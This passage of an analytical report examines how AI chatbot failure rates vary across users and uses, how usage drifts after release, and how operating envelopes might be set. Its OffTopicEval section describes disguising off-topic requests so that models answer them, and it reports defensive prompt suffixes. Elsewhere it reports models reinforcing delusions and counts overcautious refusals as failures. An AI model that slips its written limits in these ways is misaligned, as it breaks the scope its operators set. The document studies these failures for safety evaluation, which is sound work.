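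The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of these conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they sometimes helped with creative writing that appeared to be about the user's own suicide. The difference between 2% and 36% would hardly change an overall average, but it would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for a crisis service.

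Transluce also checked whether results from developer interfaces hold for consumer apps, a doubt that arose with the election questions. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that direct people to help. It could not check this for the oldest models because their companies no longer offer them in apps.

Results from an oversampled test do not describe ordinary use. Many of Transluce's imaginary users were deliberately difficult cases, like the conversations in OpenAI's own tests.

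Testers can also assess the risks to one group of users separately. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the institute received no parental alerts.

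OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Repeating the test on accounts that OpenAI confirms are fully linked could settle the dispute. If alerts depend on weeks of history, they may help heavy users but miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

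For harms that accumulate, developers could report how many users experience one failure, or five, in a month. In the example with 1,000 people, moving from even to concentrated use leaves the failure rate per reply unchanged but raises the share of users with five or more failures from almost zero to about 0.6%. To calculate these figures, a company must link each person's conversations over time, and the figures will be less accurate when people share an account or have several.

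These figures could be compared with other companies' figures only if those companies used the same definitions. In a *JAMA Network Open* study summarized by epocrates (2026), McBain and colleagues call for standardized reporting so that researchers and regulators can compare chatbots and find gaps in their safeguards.

### Privacy, caution and the total number hurt

Users can be divided into subgroups endlessly. Kempermann and colleagues tested 48 questions with nine user profiles for each, and they doubt that anyone can cover every kind of person and situation. They recommend starting with highly vulnerable people in high-stakes situations. Most developers could sensibly stop there, then add a group whenever there is a specific reason to expect frequent or serious failures. This still leaves a risk to groups that nobody has thought to list.

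Another objection is that looking for vulnerable people invades their privacy. Measuring a failure rate doesn't require identifying them, but protecting a particular person is more intrusive. For example, ChatGPT for Teens estimates whether a user is under 18 and may alert a parent. For adults, OpenAI said in February 2026 that users would soon be able to choose a trusted contact to be notified if the user might need support. Letting adults choose respects their privacy, but the feature can't help those who don't name a contact.

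NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend. An alert might have brought her help. But some people may confide in a chatbot because they believe it will tell nobody, and they might say nothing if they expected an alert.

Overcautious replies can hurt the same people. If only dangerous replies count as failures, a model can get a perfect score by refusing to discuss distress, even though this leaves some people with nobody to talk to. Standards for this stratum should count unhelpful refusals as failures too. Transluce's test gives some credit for usefulness by also measuring whether models help people connect with human support. Creative writing is harder to judge, because refusing every story about suicide would turn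 away many novelists to protect a few people in danger.

The average still matters to anyone who wants to reduce the total number of failures. In mix A, about 82% of failures happen to people who are not in acute distress. The update described at the start of this section prevents 450 failures a month in writing and coding and causes 80 more among people in distress. That would be a clear improvement if all failures were equally bad.

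Failures in different uses probably aren't equally bad. The update does more harm than good if a failure with someone in distress does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as one in writing and coding (450 ÷ 80). If distress failures have a weight of 10 and all others have a weight of 1, the harm score rises from 9.0 + 9.8 + 40 = 58.8 to 4.5 + 9.8 + 48 = 62.3 per 100,000 conversations. Choosing the weight is a moral judgment, and readers can apply their own weights only if the developer publishes the failure rate for each stratum.

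## How does the mix of uses change after release?

After a model's release, its average failure rate can change because people shift between known uses, because the failure rate within a use changes, or because people find uses that nobody tested. Engineers call such changes drift. If people only shift between known uses, a developer can correct the average by weighting each use's old failure rate by its new share of use. The other two changes require new tests.

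### Splitting a change into shares and rates

Suppose a stratum has share w and failure rate r in one period, and w′ and r′ in a later one. The change in its contribution to the average splits exactly into two parts:

w′r′ − wr = (w′ − w)(r + r′)/2 + (r′ − r)(w + w′)/2

The first part is the effect of the changed share, and the second is the effect of the changed rate. Adding up each part over all strata splits the change in the average into these two effects.

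The table applies this to the general assistant a year after release. An update has cut every failure rate by a fifth, but more people now ask about health and law, and the share of conversations with people in acute distress has tripled.

| Stratum | Share of use | Failures per 100,000 | Effect of shares | Effect of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and coding | 90% → 80% | 10 → 8 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
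| Health and law | 9.8% → 19.4% | 100 → 80 | +8.6 | −2.9 |
| Acute distress | 0.2% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 1,600 | +7.2 | −1.6 |
| All conversations | | **22.8 → 31.5** | **+14.9** | **−6.2** |

The average failure rate rises by 38% even though the model has improved at everything. A team that saw only the average might withdraw the update, which would raise the rate further, to 39.4.

The split can mislead when the mix of uses within a stratum changes. Suppose 1% of all conversations now involve a new use that fails 500 times in 100,000, and the classifier files them under writing and coding. The measured rate for that stratum would be about 14 per 100,000 instead of 8, and the model would seem to have become worse at those tasks. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advice grew from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work use in a year. A developer with a single stratum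 for work would mistake the effect of that shift for a change in the model.

### Two years of ChatGPT requests

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the free and paid plans that individuals usually use. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Rijo examined the underlying files, which contain classifications of a million requests a month from adults.

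| Share of ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Writing's share of ChatGPT requests fell, but the number of writing requests still rose if total requests grew by more than 59% over the period.

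The effect of these shifts depends on how much failure rates differ between uses. If media requests fail twice as often as all others, their growth from 2.0% to 8.8% raises the average failure rate by about 7%. If they fail five times as often, the same growth raises it by about 25%.

Some apparent changes come from the measurement. HCAMag's *What employees really use AI for at work* cites OpenAI's 2025 study, which classified 47% of messages as work in June 2024, while the newer data put the share at 51.6% one month later. Both used the same written instructions for classifying messages. Work use probably didn't rise by almost 5 percentage points in a month, so the samples or the classifying models must differ. Trend studies should therefore take all their figures from one release of the data.

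### Weekends and school holidays

The mix of uses on Claude.ai changed noticeably in three months. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter break in some countries. Comparing one week in November with one in February can't separate a lasting trend from the effects of the school calendar, but comparing February 2026 with February 2027 could.

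The weekly cycle affects sensitive uses too. Anthropic found that conversations shift on weekends from business letters and slide decks toward emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. If the distress share in mix A rose from 0.2% to 0.3% every Saturday, and the share of writing and coding fell to match, the average failure rate would rise from 22.8 to 24.8 and then fall again on Monday. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays would prevent a false alarm.

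### Why the mix changes

Later adopters often use a system differently from early ones. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied people who apparently began using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Over that period, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. But most of the about 12,000 individuals they followed kept their habits, and the overall shift came mainly from newcomers who used Copilot differently from the start.

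According to HCAMag, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT reached the opposite conclusion, that the share of work use fell mainly because of changes within each group of users, not because of new arrivals. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as at the start. That count is a running total, so it cannot fall even when someone settles into a single kind of task. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the kinds of task in each quarter of a person's time on Copilot and found a decrease of roughly 10% to 30%.

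People may also use the two products differently. A developer can check what is changing the mix in its own product by using sign-up dates as the strata in the formula above. The best preview of the future mix comes from recent sign-ups if newcomers are causing the change, and from long-standing users if people change how they use the product as they gain experience.

Public conversations may not reliably show these trends. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* found use broadening toward reflective and personal topics, but its data come from WildChat, a public dataset. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains many automated prompts. Research-style questions became less common in WildChat but more common on Copilot.

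New abilities also draw people to new uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. The share grew throughout the year, so the release probably explains only part of the increase.

Price probably matters too, though OpenAI's data do not isolate its effect. The company offers free and low-cost plans, and its user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. That could raise the average failure rate if failures on other tasks are also more common in those languages, as they are on voting questions.

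Some users move to specialized products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, and Anthropic sees coding move from Claude.ai to Claude Code. These moves can raise a chatbot's average failure rate without making anyone worse off. If half the writing and coding conversations in mix A moved elsewhere, 55,000 of every 100,000 conversations would remain, and the number of failures would fall from 22.8 to 18.3. Because conversations would fall by a larger proportion than failures, the failure rate would rise from 22.8 to 33.3 per 100,000.

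People who are less able to check a model's results can also start using it for the same tasks. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US users. Among messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A small-business owner who asks ChatGPT to review a contract may miss an error that a lawyer would catch. More errors would then cause harm, even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

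### Untested uses and off-label drugs

An assistant used mainly for work can also come to be used for emotional support. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually brought up more sensitive topics, including health and mental health. The range of topics grew faster after OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the new model may have encouraged the change. Coding is still the most common use of Claude.ai, but people also turn to it for support on weekends. A developer that tested only weekday office work would learn little about those conversations.

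Another example is health-related documentation, which OpenAI lists among the fastest-growing work tasks on ChatGPT's individual plans in early 2026. A hospital can test an assistant on its own records before buying it, but an employee who uses a personal account skips that step.

Entirely new tasks seem less common than new people taking up existing ones. Almost every task in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in an earlier sample. However, Anthropic sorted the conversations using a fixed US list of occupational tasks, so a new use outside work would not show up.

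Medicine has long experience with untested uses. Once US regulators approve a drug for one purpose, doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* cites an estimate that 21% of prescriptions are off-label and that 73% of those lack scientific support. It also notes that doctors can discover useful treatments this way.

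Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions. Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 months of approved use and 19.7 per 10,000 months of off-label use. After statistical adjustment, off-label use that lacked strong supporting evidence had 1.54 times the risk of approved use (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). Off-label use with strong supporting evidence had 1.10 times the risk (0.88 to 1.38), which is consistent with no extra risk but also with a moderate increase.

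HMP Global Learning Network reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. The average over all use was 13.2 adverse events, only 6% above the rate for approved use, so anyone watching only the average would hardly have noticed the higher rate in off-label use.

Patients prescribed drugs off-label may already have been more vulnerable, as an expert points out in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*. That may be why drug companies left them out of trials. The adjustment may not have removed this difference, so off-label use might cause less of the extra harm than the ratios suggest.

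The study suggests that AI developers should worry more about whether a use has been tested than whether it appears in their marketing. Untested uses are harder to find with a chatbot, though, because its developer usually has to infer the purpose from the conversation, whereas the Quebec clinics' software let doctors record the reason for each prescription.

### What to monitor

A small shift toward a dangerous use can add more failures than a large shift between safer ones. At the general assistant's original failure rates, moving 0.1% of conversations from writing to acute distress adds about 2.0 failures per 100,000, while moving 2% from writing to health and law adds 1.8. The developer should therefore measure the distress share much more precisely than the others.

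This is difficult with the classifier described earlier, which catches 90% of distress conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a weekly sample of 100,000 conversations, a rise in the true share of distress conversations from 0.2% to 0.3% would increase the flags from about 1,178 to 1,267. Chance can move the weekly count by nearly 70 in either direction. An increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would also look almost the same as the real rise. The developer therefore also needs to rerun the classifier regularly on conversations that people have labeled.

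A developer could look for new uses by pooling recent and older conversations, sorting them into groups, and examining any group made up mostly of recent ones. Someone would then have to decide whether existing tests cover that group. Sorting each period separately would be less reliable, since Clio's groups vary from run to run. A growing share of conversations that fit no existing category is another warning sign.

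The failure rate within a use can change even when that use's share of the mix stays the same, so failure rates need separate checks. A developer could grade a fresh sample of conversations from the most dangerous strata every month, and confirm any apparent rise on new conversations before acting on it.

### When to retest

When usage shifts between well-tested uses, the first step is to recalculate the average failure rate for the new mix. If that average and the rate in every important stratum stay below the acceptable limit, more tests would add little.

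Growth in untested uses is a better reason to retest. Suppose the acceptable limit is 50 failures per 100,000, the tested uses average 22.8, and the developer cautiously assumes that untested uses fail as often as distress conversations. The overall average reaches 50 when the untested share *q* satisfies

22.8(1 − q) + 2,000q = 50

This gives a *q* of about 1.4%. Starting new tests when the share reaches half that would leave time to finish them before it reaches the limit.

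The size of a shift is an unreliable guide to its effect on performance. Leest and colleagues developed a method for estimating the effect when the correct outcomes are not yet known. It allows for changes both in the population and in how the system records people:

1. Take past cases with known outcomes.
2. Find out which parts of the data system have changed, and reproduce those changes in the past cases.
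3. Give more weight to the kinds of people who have become more common, using only data that the recording changes did not affect.
4. Run the model on these altered cases and score its predictions.

The researchers tested the method on 15 datasets with simulated faults. For the music-streaming customers with some data missing, assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Ordinary reweighting reduced the error to 4.9 points, and the full method reduced it to 3.0. For loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change was more accurate than the full method on one measure of performance.

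It also missed a sharp decline in one week of a 12-week example, when the number of customers leaving nearly doubled. Reweighting cannot reproduce a change in behavior that the available data do not capture.

These experiments used models that make predictions from tables of data, so they do not show how well the method would work for chatbots, but separating the two kinds of change still applies. When a company replaces its conversation classifier, it can run the new classifier on old conversations. Any difference between the new and old labels must come from the change in classifier, because the users and their requests are the same.

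### New tools and more autonomy

Reweighting can correct for a gradual shift between known uses, but new tools and more autonomy can change the failure rate within every use at once. Anthropic compared conversations in its chat and Cowork products with sessions in Claude Code. Claude made more of the decisions in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the difference persisted when both groups used the same model.

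A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a typical Claude Code session had a single prompt from the user. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of noticing an early error each time they read the draft. The error would remain 80% of the time after one reading, but only about 5% of the time after 13 (0.8¹³). Someone who misses an error once will probably miss it again, so the real difference is likely to be smaller. Even so, a failure rate for finished blog posts in chat would be a poor estimate for Claude Code.

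Tools also make new kinds of failure possible. A chatbot without access to email cannot send a private message to the wrong person, so the absence of such errors is no evidence of how often it would make them with access.

Some earlier evidence remains useful when a developer gives a model access to email. If the model often invents facts in conversation, it will probably do so in emails too. But the developer would still need to test how often the model sends those emails without asking, and how often the user can stop it in time. The developer should therefore retest the model after adding email access, even if the mix of uses has not changed.

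## Can a general-purpose model be given an operating envelope?

A company can define an operating envelope for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model, such as an app that prescribes acne creams. Defining one for the model itself is much harder. Researchers have proposed several ways to write down the limits, but models do not reliably stay within them. In one 2025 test, the best models answered fewer than 5% of the off-topic requests they should have refused, while several others answered most of the disguised ones.

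### Khlaaf's hazard table

Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain (ODD) from driving by describing AI use in five categories: application, users, vector, protected characteristics and assets. A "vector" is the part of the system through which harm arises, such as its training data or its interface. The categories become columns in a table of hazards, which an assessor fills in for one intended use at a time:

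1. Choose an application, such as health, and the part of the system to examine.
2. Go through the other categories and list the hazards that their combinations could create.
3. Rate each hazard's severity and frequency.
4. Propose ways to reduce the risk. These become safety requirements for the system.
5. Rate the hazards again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups. The hazard arises when someone uses it on a person with nonwhite skin, because it may miss a cancer. She rates this "critical", the second of four levels of severity, and "probable", the second of five levels of frequency. A developer might respond by requiring a minimum detection rate for every skin tone, or might limit where the tool may operate by blocking results for skin tones with too few test images.

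Khlaaf considers it unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a general model on every conceivable task. She instead wants each application assessed separately, even when several share a hazard, because the hazard's causes and consequences can differ between applications. This is manageable for a company with one product, but not for the owner of a general assistant.

The frequency column, where a measured failure rate would go, is the weakest part of the method. Khlaaf leaves how to estimate frequencies to future research. In an example she adapts from earlier work, "occasional" covers rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so a model's failure rate could fall 50-fold and stay in the same category.

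### Drawing the boundary from data

Engineers can also derive an ODD from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give every possible condition a score from 0 to 1 for how well it belongs. Each recorded condition *i* contributes a function αᵢ that equals 1 at that condition and falls toward 0 with distance. The overall score for a condition *x* is

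α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…

If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share, such as 10%, of the records they have held back. If they know of conditions the system must avoid, the method shrinks the functions around those conditions until the conditions have low scores.

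The researchers tried this on experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, whose true ODD they knew. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the 10% threshold, it rejected 41% of the valid test conditions for the vertical-maneuver system and 54% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD.

A chatbot company could try something similar, since tools like Clio already turn descriptions of conversations into lists of numbers. But these lists usually have hundreds of dimensions, and Christensen and colleagues tested their method on at most twelve. They also warn that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The companionship app in the earlier example has many conversations with people in acute distress, so the method would put those conversations inside the envelope even though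 2% of them fail. The company would first have to measure failure rates and mark the dangerous uses as exclusions.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an ODD much as the car industry does, but applies the idea to any AI-based system and to the machine-learning components inside it. They say their method supports some objectives in EASA's concept paper on AI, including continuous safety assessment. This approach suits collision avoidance, whose inputs are quantities such as altitude and speed, much better than it suits a chatbot.

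Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to relying on any operating domain described in human terms. A machine-learning model processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it fails may not be the ones that confuse people. Their example is an image classifier that labeled street art on a building as a bus. They fear that more testing within a domain described in human terms will create false confidence. They propose probing the trained model to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

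Chatbots have the same problem. In the medical experiment described earlier, two people reported the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice. Any description of permitted questions would have allowed both messages or excluded both.

### Claims that hold only inside an envelope

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims in such cases. A "constrained" claim says that a system is safe under stated conditions, such as when authorized employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data. An "envelope-constrained" claim also requires detecting when the system has left its validated limits. The system must then stop, reduce what it does or hand over to a person, much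 as a driverless car must come to a safe stop when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

Suppose the general assistant's owner excludes acute distress from the envelope and uses the earlier classifier, which catches 90% of these conversations, to hand them to human staff. If the handovers work, failures in this group fall from 4.0 to 0.4 per 100,000 conversations. But a service with 10 million conversations a month would have about 118,000 handovers, roughly 85% of them false alarms.

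The claim therefore depends on both how well the detector works and what happens after it triggers. For example, handing a user over to a two-hour queue might be worse than letting the chatbot reply.

### Do models stay on topic?

The simplest way to limit a chatbot is to tell it what it may discuss. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each set described the assistant's role and which requests to accept or refuse, with examples of both.

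Every assistant got 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 factual questions on unrelated subjects it should refuse. Another model then disguised the unrelated questions as part of the assistant's job. For instance, a geography question might appear in a story about booking an appointment. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. The table gives results in English for eight of them.

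| Model | Proper requests refused | Plain off-topic requests answered | Disguised off-topic requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
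| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The results still show that a company cannot assume a model will stay within a written limit, even when the model is very good at other tasks.

The best model depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a bank's assistant gets 10,000 requests, including 200 that are off-topic, and 4 of those 200 are disguised. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 would wrongly answer about 5 off-topic requests and wrongly refuse about 93 proper ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would answer almost no off-topic requests but would refuse about 510 proper ones. The bank might reasonably prefer GPT-5, unless it expects people to disguise requests on purpose.

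Lei and colleagues also tried adding a sentence or two after each user's message. In one version, they told the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions. Llama-3.3 then answered 14.6% of the disguised questions instead of 95.8%, and still refused fewer than 2% of proper requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same addition cut the share of disguised questions answered from 63% to 6% but raised refusals of proper requests from 3% to 43%. In a second version, they asked the model to restate the request in its shortest form before responding. Both versions reduced the share of disguised questions GPT-5 answered only moderately, from 37% to about 26%. A company would need to test such a fix on its own model and requests.

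One failure makes others more likely. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 69% of the disguised questions, but only 3% after it had answered one. Tests with single messages could therefore badly underestimate how often a long conversation leaves the envelope.

The researchers treat answers to harmless trivia as a sign that a model might also break more important rules. That is plausible but unproven, since a model could break a rule against answering geography questions and still follow its rules about customers' account details.

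### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

A company can remove the options it doesn't want an AI to have, rather than rely on the AI to refuse. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the limits. The service is for adults in Utah, offers only topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments.

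Human oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At a 4% disagreement rate, about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would receive a prescription that a physician would have written differently. The physician might notice a day later. That delay probably matters little for an acne cream but could matter a lot for an opioid, so the short list of drugs makes the looser review easier to justify.

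The reviews can find common errors but not rare ones. Even if physicians found no serious error in 500 patients, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

Some of Nolla's limits are also easier to enforce than others. Software can guarantee that the AI never prescribes a drug that isn't on the list, but excluding severe acne depends on a person or the AI recognizing it. If the AI mistakes a severe case for a mild one, it will be operating outside its envelope even if it prescribes a permitted cream.

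Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers many more drugs but a simpler decision. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI may only renew prescriptions that a doctor first issued, and only for 190 common drugs, which exclude painkillers, injectables and ADHD medication. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from a law firm, adds that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Checking each class separately keeps a high error rate in one class from being hidden by low rates in others. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the error rate for that class was below 1.2%.

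Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law is also unsettled. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs FDA review.

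Utah's application process comes fairly close to asking for a target deployment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks companies whom their product serves and which vulnerable groups, such as minors or pregnant patients, can use it. The second question is especially useful because a company might otherwise describe only its intended customers. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state also has outside experts review the proposal and tries to make a demonstration version fail. The office describes the 12-month agreements as a way to gather data, not as endorsements.

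### Limits on who may use a product

Nolla's restriction to adults limits who can use it, not the tasks they can use it for. General chatbots have begun to use such limits too. ChatGPT, for example, estimates whether a user is under 18. Any method of estimating age will misclassify some people.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are minors, and its age estimator catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Out of 100,000 users, 500 minors would get the adult version. The teenage version would have 4,500 minors and 4,750 adults, so most of its users would be adults. A stricter setting that caught 98% of minors but flagged 15% of adults would leave only 100 minors in the adult version, but it would put 14,250 adults in the teenage version. Letting adults prove their age with an identity document would correct many of these errors, but some people would refuse to provide one.

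These error rates are invented, and a company that relies on an age limit should publish its real ones. It should also report failure rates separately for minors who get through, because those minors may differ from others. For example, a teenager who lies about being 18 may be looking for the conversations that the limit is meant to prevent.

Age is also an imperfect stand-in for vulnerability. An age limit leaves every adult in acute distress inside the envelope.

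### The model, the product or the task

Developers can place a limit in the model, in a product built on it, or around a single task.

| Place | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model refuses to help anyone build a weapon | The limit follows the model into every product | The model often cannot tell who is asking or why |
| Product | The app can prescribe only from a list of acne creams | Software can enforce the limit | Someone must test each product |
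| Task | An agent must ask before deleting a customer's files | The limit can fit the circumstances | Every risky action needs a check |

Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that come from a model's own behavior, such as learned refusals, from controls outside it, such as blocked internet access. An engineer can inspect a product to confirm that it has no internet access, but to show that a model will refuse a request, testers have to try many ways of asking. Even then, the results of OffTopicEval suggest that a request disguised in a new way may still succeed.

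Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer can hold all the limits for an AI agent, because the information needed to check them arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care facility. Before the robot moves, the system can check whether the plan conflicts with rest hours. It can learn only later that staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15 and that a corridor is dark. It then cancels the visit to Room 15 and limits the robot's speed in the corridor. While the robot moves, another layer controls its motion.

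The second check sets an "autonomy envelope", which limits how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. If conditions fall outside the ODD, the system restricts the plan or asks a person to take over.

Bensalem and colleagues also show how to combine guarantees from the three layers. If each holds with probability 99%, all three hold together with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are related. But they have not built and tested the whole system, and they list estimating those probabilities as an open problem.

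For most commercial uses, the product is probably the best place to start setting limits, because the company that sells it can remove tools and menu options without relying on the model's judgment. Limits in the model make more sense for help that would be dangerous to give anyone, and limits on single tasks for actions that are hard to undo.

### Objections to narrow envelopes

Many limits are hard to state in words. For example, a rule against giving financial advice leaves unclear whether a bank's assistant may say which of two debts costs more. OffTopicEval largely avoids this difficulty because it kept only the on-topic requests that all three human checkers agreed on, and its off-topic requests were plainly unrelated. Errors are probably more common near the boundary of what a real product permits. A company could ask several employees to sort real requests into permitted and forbidden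 ones, then rewrite the rule wherever they disagree. If that fails, a fixed menu of options may work better than a written rule.

Another objection is that people will take forbidden requests elsewhere. If the companionship app turned away everyone in acute distress, its failure rate would fall from 141 to about 43 per 100,000 conversations. But if those people then had the same conversations with another chatbot that failed just as often, the total number of failures would not change, and the app's owner could still truthfully report a threefold improvement. Such a limit does good only if people end up somewhere safer, so the owner should measure how many reach a crisis line or another person after the app turns them away.

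Narrow limits also make a model less general, though a company can keep the strict ones for risky uses. For example, a general assistant could explain what a medicine does and leave doses for individual patients to a version that a hospital has tested. Users would lose some help that might have benefited them, particularly people who cannot easily see a doctor. This loss should count in the decision, as Nolla's argument for expanding access to care suggests.

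The most troubling possibility is that a company declares a narrow envelope for its tests and ignores it once the product is on sale, which keeps failures out of the test without preventing any of them. Suppose a company tests an assistant only on writing and coding, where it fails 10 times per 100,000 conversations, and declares that it is not for people in distress. If those people still make up 1% of its conversations and it fails at the earlier rate of 2,000 per 100,000 with them, the real average is about 30 per 100,000, three times the declared figure.

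Regulators could respond by judging a product's envelope by how the company advertises the product and which requests it actually answers, as the European Commission's draft guidelines partly do. They could also require companies to publish the share of answered requests that fall outside the envelope. A company that found substantial outside use would then have to either block it or test it and include its failure rate in the published average. This kind of monitoring seems uncommon so far. Of the 112 studies of safety cases that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most about 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and action after release.
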